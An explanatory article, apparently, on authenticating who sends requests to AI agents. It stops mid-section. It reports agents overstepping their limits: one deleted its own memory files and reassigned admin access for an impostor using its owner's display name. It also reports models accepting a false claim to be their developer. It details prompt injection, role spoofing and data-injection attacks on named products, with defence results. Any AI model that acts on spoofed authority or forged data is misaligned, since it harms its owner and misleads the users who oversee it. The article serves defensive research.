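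ARC may be retired. The DMARC group's charter, in IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, cites low uptake and insufficient impact as the grounds. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) recommended in April that unrelated senders and receivers stop relying on it, but the IETF hasn't approved the draft. Suped's *ARC is being retired* reports that on 14 November the group's chair proposed dropping the draft and reconsidering ARC once its intended successor, DKIM2, is finished. Suped also notes that ARC remains useful where the receiver has independently assessed the forwarder.

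DKIM2 would have each server that handles a message add its own signature. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) specifies that the signature covers both a hash of the message's current contents and details of its transmission. The chain of signatures also records what each handler changed, according to PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained*. Martin and colleagues listed a similar idea in 2016, in which a receiver would use such a record to undo the changes and recover the text the author signed. Ben's server could then remove the tag and footer and check Ana's signature on the rest.

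The working group is still revising DKIM2. Clayton and colleagues published the ninth revision of their draft on 1 November 2026, and in August PowerDMARC reported that no major mailbox provider yet supported the protocol.

### What changes when an agent relays the message

A mailing list usually forwards the author's sentences unchanged, but an agent may rewrite them. Suppose a company's finance director signs a message to an assistant agent: "Have the Harlow invoice paid once the goods arrive." The assistant writes to the payments agent, "The director wants the Harlow invoice paid." The director's signature doesn't cover the new sentence, which omits the condition about the goods. Checking the channel would show only that the request came from the assistant's genuine account.

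DKIM2 would let recipients undo a change such as an added footer, but no program can reconstruct the director's wording from the paraphrase. The assistant would have to attach the signed original. The payments agent could then verify what the director wrote, but it would still have to judge whether the paraphrase asks for the same thing.

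## A stranger using the owner's name: the Agents of Chaos experiment

A stranger can mislead an agent by writing to it under its owner's name, without tampering with any message. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that refused such a stranger in one chat and obeyed the same stranger in another.

### What the agent could see of each sender

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break a group of working agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat apps, email, files and a command line. Each agent had its own virtual machine and an owner who controlled it. Other people could also talk to the agents, mainly on the chat service Discord.

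The agent in this case, Ash, used the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions, a profile of its owner and its memory in text files, and adds the main files to the model's input on every turn. Ash could edit all the files.

Discord gives each sender a display name, which the user can change at will, and a user ID, which stays the same. Ash could read both. The display name is the claimed origin, and the account behind the user ID is the channel. (Discord also uses the word "channel" for its chat rooms, which are simply chats here.)

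### The same stranger in two chats

The stranger, a researcher who didn't own Ash, first asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The stranger then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same chat. Ash noticed that the user ID was still the stranger's and refused again.

Next, the stranger opened a private chat with Ash, still as "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had formed. It judged from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner. It went along with a request to shut down the system and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of past conversations. The stranger also got Ash to change its own name and reassign administrative access.

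The stranger used the same account in both chats, so checking the account would have given the same result in both. Ash refused in the first chat based on that chat's history. As a partial fix, Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions, which would give the agent a channel record with one entry. This would help only if Ash could also read a sender's ID in a new chat, so Ash probably had access to the stranger's ID there but had nothing to compare it with.

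Shapira and colleagues caution that other services may not offer a stable ID. They also argue that a model can't reliably authenticate instructions, because it reads instructions and data as one stream of text. A program outside the model can check the sender instead, but it has to compare user IDs rather than display names. NIST's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US standards agency's database of software flaws, reports that before release 2026.5.7, OpenClaw's list of permitted Discord senders could match display names, so a stranger could get in by taking a name on the list. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) reports the same flaw in the list for Slack, a workplace chat service. According to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, name matching is now off by default, and the name of the setting that restores it begins with "dangerously".

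### How often the attack works

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures are possible, and one example is enough for that. They didn't try to measure how often such attacks succeed. Several researchers had posed as the owner without success before someone found a method that worked, and the team didn't document every failed attempt, so the case can't be used to calculate a success rate. The method worked again after the two weeks were over, when a researcher posed as Chris and told Ash about an invented emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond.

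Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, rebuilt the study's eleven cases and ran them on six models. One of the six made the dangerous tool call in the case with the false owner. In a larger test, 15 models faced eight attacks drawn from the same study, and the 14 that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them. Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, and Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, each refused half.

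Kodathala ran each attack five times at different randomness settings and counted it as successful if any run produced the dangerous call. A model's chance of failing on a single try may therefore be lower than these figures. Even so, the protection an owner gets from relying on the model's judgement varies greatly between models.

### Models that grade their own identity test

A model that rejects a bare claim of identity may still accept it later in the conversation. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested this on five models with a user who claimed to have helped develop them. For four of the models, the procedure went as follows:

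1. The user made the claim and asked the model whether it could verify it from the conversation alone.
2. The user asked the model to write ten questions that would tell an original developer from an ordinary user.
3. The user answered those questions by combining documented information about the model's family with detailed engineering explanations.
4. The model chose a verdict: Verified, Not Verified or Cannot Verify.

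The fifth model, Llama 3.2, went through a longer conversation using the same kind of test. All five models rejected the unsupported claim. Claude then refused to write a test, which ended the procedure. ChatGPT wrote one but concluded that the answers could show knowledge but not identity, and returned Cannot Verify. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 returned Verified, and Qwen welcomed the user back to the team. Llama 3.2 also accepted the user as its original developer. Abbas and Xu report only one outcome for each model, so three acceptances out of five don't establish a failure rate either.

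The three models that accepted the claim had written the questions, set the marking criteria and marked the answers without any record of who their developers were. Anyone with convincing answers passes, because the quiz, unlike an active challenge, doesn't send a secret to a place only the real developer can reach. Harder questions wouldn't fix this, because another model could help with the answers.

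Abbas and Xu distinguish false authentication from access escalation. False authentication means that the model treats an identity as established although nothing outside the conversation has established it. Access escalates only if the user can then obtain or do something that was off limits before. When asked, Qwen and Mistral answered that the Verified label brought no new permissions. Llama claimed that it could see hidden details of the system it was running on, some of which didn't match the actual machine, but it still refused to give out API keys and other secrets.

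This evidence of safe behaviour is fairly weak, because for Qwen and Mistral it consists of the models' statements about what they would do. Abbas and Xu observed no tool calls. They warn that the label becomes dangerous once software copies it into an agent's memory or uses it to authorise a tool. In Ash's case, false authentication led directly to real damage, because Ash already had permission to delete the files and no program outside the model checked who was asking.

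### Three acceptance rules

A reverse-path check for Ash would compare the account behind a message with the accounts on record for Chris. Let *o* be the claimed originator of a request, *c* the channel by which it arrived, and *R(o)* the set of channels on record for *o*. Let *p(o)* be the one channel in *R(o)* that the agent would currently use to write to *o*. Three acceptance rules then correspond to strict, feasible-path and loose uRPF:

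| Rule | Accepts the request if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | *c* = *p(o)* | It came from the account to which the agent would reply. |
| Feasible | *c* is in *R(o)* | It came from any account on record for that person. |
| Loose | *R(o)* is not empty | The record includes that person, whichever account sent the request. |

OpenClaw already stores something close to *R(o)* and *p(o)* for another purpose. In an example from OpenClaw's *Channel docking*, a user named Alice has one entry linking her Telegram, Discord and Slack accounts. If she starts a task on Telegram and then moves to Discord, a command switches the agent's replies to her Discord account. The list of linked accounts corresponds to *R(o)*, and the current reply address corresponds to *p(o)*.

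OpenClaw uses the links to deliver replies, not to grant access. A program could also read them in reverse to check a message's claimed origin, as a router does with its forwarding table. Because the same links deliver replies, an owner might notice a wrong entry when a reply went to the wrong place. This applies only to owners who set up the links.

The operator should apply the rule only to requests that need the owner's authority, because Ash was also supposed to talk to other people. A check on claimed names won't stop strangers who don't pose as someone else. The agents in the study complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one handed over 124 email records.

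The record also has to be stored outside the agent's own files, since the stranger persuaded Ash to rewrite those. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, describes attacks that plant false trust information in the owner's profile. It classes them as harder to detect than invented facts, because trust preferences are subjective and can't be checked against outside evidence.

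### Four requests under one name

Suppose the record for Chris lists a Discord account and a Telegram account, and the agent currently replies on Discord. Four requests to delete the agent's files arrive, each under Chris's name:

| Request | Strict | Feasible | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris, from the usual Discord account | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| An impostor, from another Discord account with the display name "Chris" | Refuse | Refuse | Accept (improper permit) |
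| Chris, from a WhatsApp account on a new phone with a new number | Refuse (improper block) | Refuse (improper block) | Accept |
| A thief, from Chris's usual Discord account | Accept (improper permit) | Accept (improper permit) | Accept (improper permit) |

Ash's behaviour in the private chat matched the loose rule, since it recognised the name and ignored the account.

The strict and feasible rules give the same result for all four requests. If Chris writes from Telegram, the feasible rule accepts the request but the strict rule refuses it. Most owners use several accounts, so the strict rule would often refuse their legitimate requests. However, it gives some extra protection if an attacker takes over an account that Chris no longer uses but never removed from the record.

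Each rule gets two of the four requests wrong, and so would any other rule that only checks the account against the record. Chris and the thief both use the listed Discord account, while the impostor and Chris on the new phone both use unlisted accounts. The program can't distinguish the two requests in each pair, so it must accept both or refuse both. Since one request comes from Chris and the other doesn't, it makes one error per pair.

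The errors don't cost the same. If the program refuses Chris on the new phone, Chris loses some time. If it accepts the impostor, the agent's files are gone. For destructive requests, the feasible rule is therefore a better choice than the loose one. (If Chris had signed in to the old Discord account on the new phone, the channel would be unchanged and every rule would accept the request.)

Signatures have trouble with the same two pairs. In Kodathala's system, each user signs every message with a secret key, and a program on a separate machine decides whether that user may make the tool call. Chris's new phone has no key until someone sets one up, and a thief who takes the old phone may get its key.

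Kodathala's results show how much correct identification matters. The program blocked the attack in all nine of the study's cases that permissions or usage limits could address, while rules based only on the requested action blocked four. In the other five, the attacker asked for something the owner was allowed to do, so only the sender's identity could distinguish a good request from a bad one. The test gave the program each caller's correct role, so it didn't measure how well the program detects a false identity. Kodathala also found that the program works only if the agent has no other way to act. In trials with two agent systems that still had their built-in tools, the model used those tools and never consulted the program.

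### Confirmation through a known channel

A program can separate the impostor from Chris on the new phone by sending a question to an account on record. This turns the passive lookup into an active challenge:

1. A request to delete files arrives under Chris's name from an unlisted WhatsApp account.
2. The program holds the request and sends a random code to Chris's Discord account, with a description of what the WhatsApp account wants to do.
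3. The program releases the request only if someone types the code into the WhatsApp chat.

Chris, who is still signed in to Discord on a laptop, can read the code and enter it on the new phone. The impostor never sees the code. Chris also learns from the message that someone is using the name.

A simple "approve" button would be easier but less safe. NIST's digital authentication guidelines no longer accept prompts that ask the user only to compare two codes and approve. Attackers have sent users repeated requests until the users approved one to stop the interruptions. The guidelines require a secret to pass between the two channels, which shows that the same person is active on both. The secret must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. Email is not allowed as the second channel. Even a code that meets these rules can fail if the impostor talks Chris into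 passing it on.

Confirmation doesn't stop the thief if the code goes to the account the thief controls. Shapira and colleagues saw agents make this mistake in another case. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents disbelieved the email and checked by messaging Andy's Discord account, where they got the reply that it was still Andy. They were right, because the email was a test, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same reply.

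To catch the thief, the program also has to confirm requests from listed accounts, using a different account from the one that sent the request. If the request came by Discord, the code would go to Telegram. This stops someone who has stolen only the Discord password, but not someone holding Chris's unlocked phone with both apps on it. It isn't possible if *R(o)* contains only one channel.

An owner who has lost every account on record can't use them to confirm a request. When the researcher offered Doug and Mira a photograph or answers to personal questions instead, they refused, and Doug pointed out that the person making the claim would be choosing the proof. His reasoning was sound, but the refusal would also have shut out a real owner whose accounts had been stolen. Owners therefore need to set up another way to prove their identity beforehand, such as the single-use recovery codes that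 NIST describes.

A successful confirmation should release one request without adding the new account to the record. NIST treats changing a registered phone number as adding a new means of authentication, with its own requirements. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes a similar separation of permissions. An unknown sender receives an eight-character code, and the software doesn't process the sender's message until the operator approves the request. Once an owner exists, approval lets the sender chat with the agent but not use owner-only commands.

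### What confirmation costs

A held request waits until the owner answers. If Chris is asleep when the code arrives, the code expires after 10 minutes under NIST's limit, and Chris has to start again in the morning. The delay can also hold up other work. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a permission prompt pauses the whole session until the user responds, although the software can forward some prompts to a phone.

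Confirmation takes more or less of the owner's attention depending mostly on which requests trigger it. Suppose Chris makes 40 privileged requests a day and starts using a new account twice a year. Chris's own activity would cause two confirmations a year if the program confirmed only requests from unlisted accounts, while confirming every privileged request to catch a thief would cause 14,600.

People stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

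These figures may exaggerate the problem for identity checks. The testers weren't working on their own projects, the prompts were about commands rather than senders, and Anthropic published the results to support an automatic replacement for such prompts. Typing a code also takes more effort than clicking "approve". Still, Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people seem to look harder at some questions. An operator would do well to ask for confirmation only for unlisted accounts and for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or changing who has administrative access.

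Strangers can also trigger confirmations, which interrupt the owner. OpenClaw limits this by sending an unknown sender a pairing message only about once an hour and allowing three pending requests per channel account. But three strangers can fill the queue, and Chris's own request from a new phone would then go unanswered until one of their requests expired or Chris cleared one from another device.

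## Text that passes for another source inside an agent's input

In the Agents of Chaos case, a program that compared Discord accounts would have stopped the stranger who posed as Ash's owner. But much of what an agent reads comes from web pages, emails and files that its tools fetch, not through anyone's chat account. An attacker who can write a web page or an email may get the model to mistake it for a message from the owner, or for a fact that the tool itself reported.

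### A physical interface and a shared input

uRPF works because a packet's sender can forge the source address but not the arrival interface, which the router gets from its own hardware.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that AT&T's telephone network once carried control signals as tones on the same path as callers' voices. In the 1960s, people made free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness lasted until a new system, standard by the 1980s, sent control commands over a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer worked.

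Schneier sees the same weakness in language models but no similar cure, because a model is useful precisely when the data it reads can change what it does. David C contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.

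### The markers a model receives

The model's input contains some reliable information about sources. The software that runs the model converts all text into tokens, which are short units such as words or parts of words. It also marks where each message starts and ends and labels it with a role, such as system (the operator's instructions), user, assistant or tool.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the boundary markers are special tokens that only the software can insert. If an attacker types the characters of a marker into a web page, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens. A model could therefore identify the role of any message by finding the last special token before it and reading the role that follows. Edelman and colleagues constructed a very small, two-layer network and proved that it can follow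 this rule even when a message contains imitation markers.

These markers are the closest thing in a model's input to a router's arrival interface, since an attacker can't write them. But a router's software applies its test to every packet, whereas a model uses whatever cues it picked up in training. In ordinary conversations, the markers, writing style and layout all indicate the same role, so a model can learn to rely on any of them and still get nearly every training example right.

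### How text passes for the user's

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested what happens when a text's role markers indicate one source but the text itself suggests another. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). They trained the probes on the same passages wrapped in each role's markers, so only the markers differed. They then marked user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

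The confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it, sometimes just stating that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command had the lowest probe scores for user text, and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

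Edelman and colleagues call it role spoofing when an attacker impersonates the user in this way. They divide the misleading cues into content, such as a message's style and meaning, and structure, such as imitation markers. To compare the two, they showed models a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. Misleading content almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers alone.

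In a test environment with tasks such as managing email and bank accounts, a fake user message that combined both cues inside a tool's output got five of six models to carry out the attacker's task at least 98.5% of the time. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 72.5% of the time. The attacker's tasks came from the same pool as the real user's, so these rates measure whether the models accepted the false identity more than whether they would do something obviously harmful.

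Edelman and colleagues compared how often models carry out harmful requests from the real user and from text in a tool's output that poses as the user. They used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing prompt injection. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the harmful tasks when the real user asked and 29.7% when the fake user did. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%, so the fake user had about as much influence as the real one on both models. Claude Opus 4.8 complied more often with the real user, at 34.8% compared with 22.0%.

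These tests made the attack easier by inserting the text without escaping it. Escaping alters quotation marks and similar characters so that they can't be confused with the tool's own formatting. With escaping in the common JSON format, the fake user still succeeded about 83% as often as the real one against both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. In AgentDojo's default format, YAML, the attack worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5. A tool's output format can therefore matter a good deal, but operators shouldn't count on it to stop the attack.

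Models also misjudge sources when nobody is attacking. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When the task was to choose a tool or write a file, models followed an operator's policy over a conflicting instruction less often if it came in a real system message than if it came in a user message labelled as the operator's policy. This held for every model and setting, with gaps of 6 to 49 percentage points, although the system message is supposed to have more authority. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either.

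### Reading the source from the model's activations

A model might represent where text came from but fail to act on it. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in Llama-3.1-8B. The model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts with the user, yet its activations contained a readable signal of how it would resolve the conflict.

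A readable signal may have little to do with the source itself, though. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained probes on four open-weight models to distinguish text marked as coming from the system, the user, a retrieved document or memory. The probes were right 97.5% to 100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But they were mostly reading the formatting. Their accuracy was already near its maximum at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, and it fell to chance when Leong removed the markers.

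Leong then ran a stricter test on two of the models, using 2,160 short texts for each. Some texts attributed an instruction to the user and others to a retrieved document, while the markers, position and quotation stayed the same or balanced out. The probes separated the two sources with 95% to 100% accuracy, which looks like evidence that the models represent provenance in the abstract. The controls pointed to another explanation:

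- The probes also perfectly separated two ways of attributing an instruction to the same source, such as "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order".
- A probe trained on first-person wording did about as well as chance, or worse, on third-person wording, and vice versa.
- The accuracy at the earliest layer exceeded a limit that Leong had set in advance, above which the result would not count as evidence of abstract provenance.

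The probes could have succeeded by detecting the attribution phrases alone. Leong therefore rejects the claim that these results show the models have an abstract sense of provenance, but notes that the results don't prove the models lack one.

The study also corrects its earlier claim that a model could recognise forged authority and obey it anyway. The first version scored GPT-4.1-mini as detecting the forgery in 148 of 150 trials, though it deleted the files in 149. That score came from counting keywords. When Leong repeated the test, the model mostly wrote that it saw no sign of a fabricated claim. Two other models, acting as judges, found at most one response in 150 that treated the claim as false. The evidence now suggests that the forgery fooled this model, so asking a model to look for forgeries before it acts isn't a dependable defence.

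### Comparing the model's reading with the true role

Edelman and colleagues use probes in a different way that doesn't require the model to represent provenance abstractly. The software that runs the model always has a record of each message's true role. A probe estimates the role that the model has assigned to each part of the message. If the probe assigns part of a tool's output to any other role, the software flags that part. This is quite close to a reverse-path check, with the true role in place of the arrival interface and the role assigned by the model in place of the source address.

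Training the probes on made-up conversations filled with random tokens prevented them from learning any typical style. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, the probes caught more than 99% of spoofed messages with no false alarms on clean conversations. The test counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries.

Asking the model who sent each passage worked as well as the probes until the attacker added a line telling the model to say everything came from a tool. That line cut this method's detection rate to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen, while the probes still caught every case. An attacker who could experiment against the probes might find a way around them too. The probes also need access to the model's activations, so a company that uses someone else's model through an online service can't add them itself.

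The probes' main limit is that they detect only text that the model assigns to the wrong role. They don't flag false information from a web page if the model correctly treats it as tool output.

### False data without an instruction

Attackers can exploit this limit because a tool's output often mixes facts from the tool with text from strangers. For example, when a tool returns an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body, but both arrive in one message with the role "tool". Even a model that identified every role correctly would have to work out which part of the message came from whom.

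*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the facts from the tool trusted data and the text from strangers untrusted data. In an agent data injection attack, the attacker formats untrusted text to resemble the tool's own records. For example, the body of one email might include text that looks like a second email from the user's colleague. A model can mistake this text for a real record because it only estimates where fields begin and end, and it often accepts punctuation that would be rejected by an ordinary program, which follows the exact punctuation between fields.

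The difference from ordinary prompt injection can be written compactly. Let *M* be the model, *I* its instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. The two attacks succeed if

- prompt injection with an instruction: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- agent data injection: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

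In agent data injection, the model responds as if the tool had supplied the attacker's text. The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with false information. The attacker doesn't have to give it any instructions.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three versions on real products:

- **A false button.** Web agents often give the model a numbered list of the items on a page. A product review can imitate an entry for a harmless button while using the number of the "Buy Now" button. An agent that tries to load more reviews then buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page items random identifiers that the attacker can't predict.
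- **A false author.** A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. A stranger posts a comment that seems to contain another comment, by the maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the stranger's command.
- **A false history.** A developer asks an agent to review a proposed code change and accept it if it is safe. The change's description imitates the record of a step in which the agent fetched harmless code. The same three coding agents accepted the change without looking at the real code.

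The false author is the clearest case of spoofing. The tool's output correctly listed the stranger as the author of the whole comment, so the model had the true origin in its input, but it used a false one given in the comment's text.

All three coding agents asked for the user's approval before running commands, but their explanations repeated the model's mistake, so a user would have read that the maintainer had recommended the fix. Claude in Chrome also asked before clicking but didn't identify the button.

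### Success rates and defences

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly from late 2025, on short questions about data that contained a forgery. The models returned the attacker's data in 31% to 43% of cases in JSON and 33% to 100% of cases on web pages. In JSON, complete forged records worked much better than forged fields that didn't form a whole record, which succeeded only 12% to 20% of the time.

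They then ran 108 attacks on AgentDojo against an agent that used GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 49.1% succeeded. Only 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions did, so the model's training had largely dealt with the familiar attack and barely touched this one. Most of the added defences did little better:

| Defence | How it works | Successful data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% |
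| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected instructions in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Another model checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | The software adds an unpredictable suffix to each field's name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | A separate model that can't use tools reads the outside data | 25.0% |
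| CaMeL, normal | The system also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tool calls the agent can make | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The system also tracks indirect influence between data | 0% |

The classifier flagged none of the 108 attacks because they contained no instructions for it to detect. AlignmentCheck approved most of them because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. The normal version of CaMeL might have done better without a bug that made it lose track of where some data came from.

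Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. Strict uRPF has a similar trade-off, as it admits the fewest forged packets but drops the most legitimate ones. The loss is much more serious here, though, because an agent that fails at most of its work is hardly worth running.

Randomised names kept usefulness at 83.3%, and Progent kept it at 81.4%. Randomisation works when the agent looks up a particular field, since the attacker can't guess the field's name. It fails when the agent processes a whole list, for example to add up transactions, because the model may count a forged entry despite its wrong name. Choi and colleagues also tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. In JSON, this cut successful attacks to 3% or less, but it also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions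 from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web links and file paths need those characters.

### What training can do

The 0.2% figure for injected instructions is good evidence that training helps. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to respect roles. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and tool messages, and the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with those above it. During training, another model repeatedly writes lower-ranked messages meant to make the model being trained break this rule, tests them on it and revises them. A short program grades each response, so the trained model can't earn a good score by persuading a lenient judge. Some tasks also penalise needless refusals.

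This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether it follows the ranking. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy. The training slightly lowered the model's win rate in a comparison of chat answers, from 71% to 66%.

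Still, determined people broke the rule in 11.8% of these tests. Training against one type of attack also may not protect against another. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers. Each copy identified the sender correctly in every new example of the attack it was trained on. The copy trained on imitation markers did not improve against misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content scored 36.2% against most imitation markers and 0% against those in Qwen's own format.

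Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may learn to resist role spoofing entirely if their training includes enough of these attacks. Developers could also redesign the model so that every token carries a role label, which would act something like an arrival interface for each piece of text. Early work on such designs reports better resistance to prompt injection but hasn't tested them against imitation markers.

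### Why the record belongs outside the model

When an action depends on who asked for it, software outside the model should record the origin and check it. That software has the true origin before it merges the text into one input, whereas the model can only infer it afterwards. A success rate of 88% is an improvement for a chatbot but too low for an agent that can send payments, especially because an attacker can keep trying.

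The software should also require proof of origin for such actions, because an attacker may not need to claim a false origin. Leong placed a casual request to delete files in the agent's memory, with a plausible reason but no claim of authority. Each of the ten models tested complied in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six complied more often than they did with a forged official notice. The models weren't disobeying the operator, whose instructions hadn't prohibited deletion. But a check that looked only for false claims of origin would not have flagged the request.

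In Leong's own system, a program outside the model admits a memory record only if it carries a valid code made with a secret key, and allows deletions only within folders the operator authorised. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. In another 600 trials, the models tried 83 times to delete files outside the authorised folders, and none of the attempts succeeded. Leong cautions that the checks follow fixed rules, so these results show that the code works as designed and don't measure how well it would withstand a skilled attacker. The program also can't check whether an authorised deletion is a good idea. When an intermediary with valid authorisation passed on a harmful request, files inside the authorised folders were lost in 31 of 42 trials.

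Training is still useful when a request's origin is genuine, since a model may notice that the request makes no sense. It also reduces the number of bad tool calls that reach the outside check. David C likewise treats training as a way to lower the risk, and recommends fixed rules outside the model to limit what it can do. One such rule reduces the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

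A simple program could have prevented the false-author attack by reading the author field of each comment with an ordinary parser and giving the model only the maintainer's comments. The forged comment was part of the stranger's comment, so it would never have reached the model. This works when the user wants the agent to act only on one person's words. An agent that has to read strangers' reviews before it buys something needs their text in its input, so a program that checks the purchase needs information about which text influenced the purchase.

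## Tracing tool calls back to the user's request

Software outside the model can protect an agent's user by pausing each tool call just before it runs and checking its arguments, which are the values the agent has filled in, such as an account number and an amount. For each argument, the software traces the value back to its source and checks whether that source is allowed to determine it.

Among working systems for agents, this one is the closest to uRPF's reverse lookup. It uses a provenance label on each value instead of the arrival interface, and a set of permitted sources instead of the forwarding table. According to *PACE* (2026), defences for agents differ in what they trust for this purpose: a plan, a policy drawn from the user's request, recorded provenance, or a learned distinction between instructions and data.

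### Why each argument needs its own label

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of a web page. The recipient comes from the user and the message body comes from the page. In an attack, text on the page supplies the recipient as well. The tool call contains untrusted text in both cases, so a program that checks only for untrusted text has to block both or allow both. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proves that any monitor that makes one decision for the whole call must get one of the two cases wrong.

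Routers have the same difficulty when an honest customer and a forger share a link, and more accurate routing data doesn't help. Finer labels do help with tool calls, because software that labels a message's recipient and body separately can require the recipient to come from the user and let the body come from anywhere.

### What Agent-Sentry records

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a defence that learns what an agent's legitimate tool calls look like from its past runs. It checks calls to tools that act, but not calls to tools that retrieve information. It also divides the retrieval tools by who controls their content. An email program's contact list counts as trusted, but the emails don't, because strangers can write them.

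For every argument, Agent-Sentry stores the value, its source, and how the model obtained it (copied word for word, derived from the source, or generated). The source can be the user's prompt, one or more earlier tool calls, or both. Suppose a user writes, "Find the Harlow invoice in my email and pay it." The agent makes two calls:

1. It searches the email for "Harlow", a word it copied from the prompt.
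2. It sends money, with an account number and an amount that it copied from the result of the search.

Agent-Sentry turns this record into a provenance graph, a diagram of which steps supplied which values. Its points are the prompt and the two calls. An arrow labelled with the search term runs from the prompt to the search, and two more, labelled "recipient" and "amount", run from the search to the payment. Following the "recipient" arrow backwards leads to an untrusted email. The graph also shows when a value has passed through several untrusted sources in a row, which may mean an attacker is trying to disguise its origin.

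Agent-Sentry's weak point is that it relies on the agent's own model to report the sources. It adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool's input form, has the model fill them in, and removes them before the tool runs. Wang and colleagues rank such self-reports as the weakest kind of provenance, below records that the surrounding software produces as it runs. In a reverse-path check, by contrast, the router itself observes which interface a packet arrived on.

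Agent-Sentry therefore compares the model's reports with the text. If the model attributes an account number to the prompt, but the number appears only in an email, the program can detect the mismatch. It treats any source it can't identify as hostile. These comparisons work well for values that the model copies exactly, but probably less well for text it has rewritten. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the comparisons reduce the dependence on the model but don't remove it.

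### Three layers of decision

Agent-Sentry passes a call to the next layer only if the current one can't settle it:

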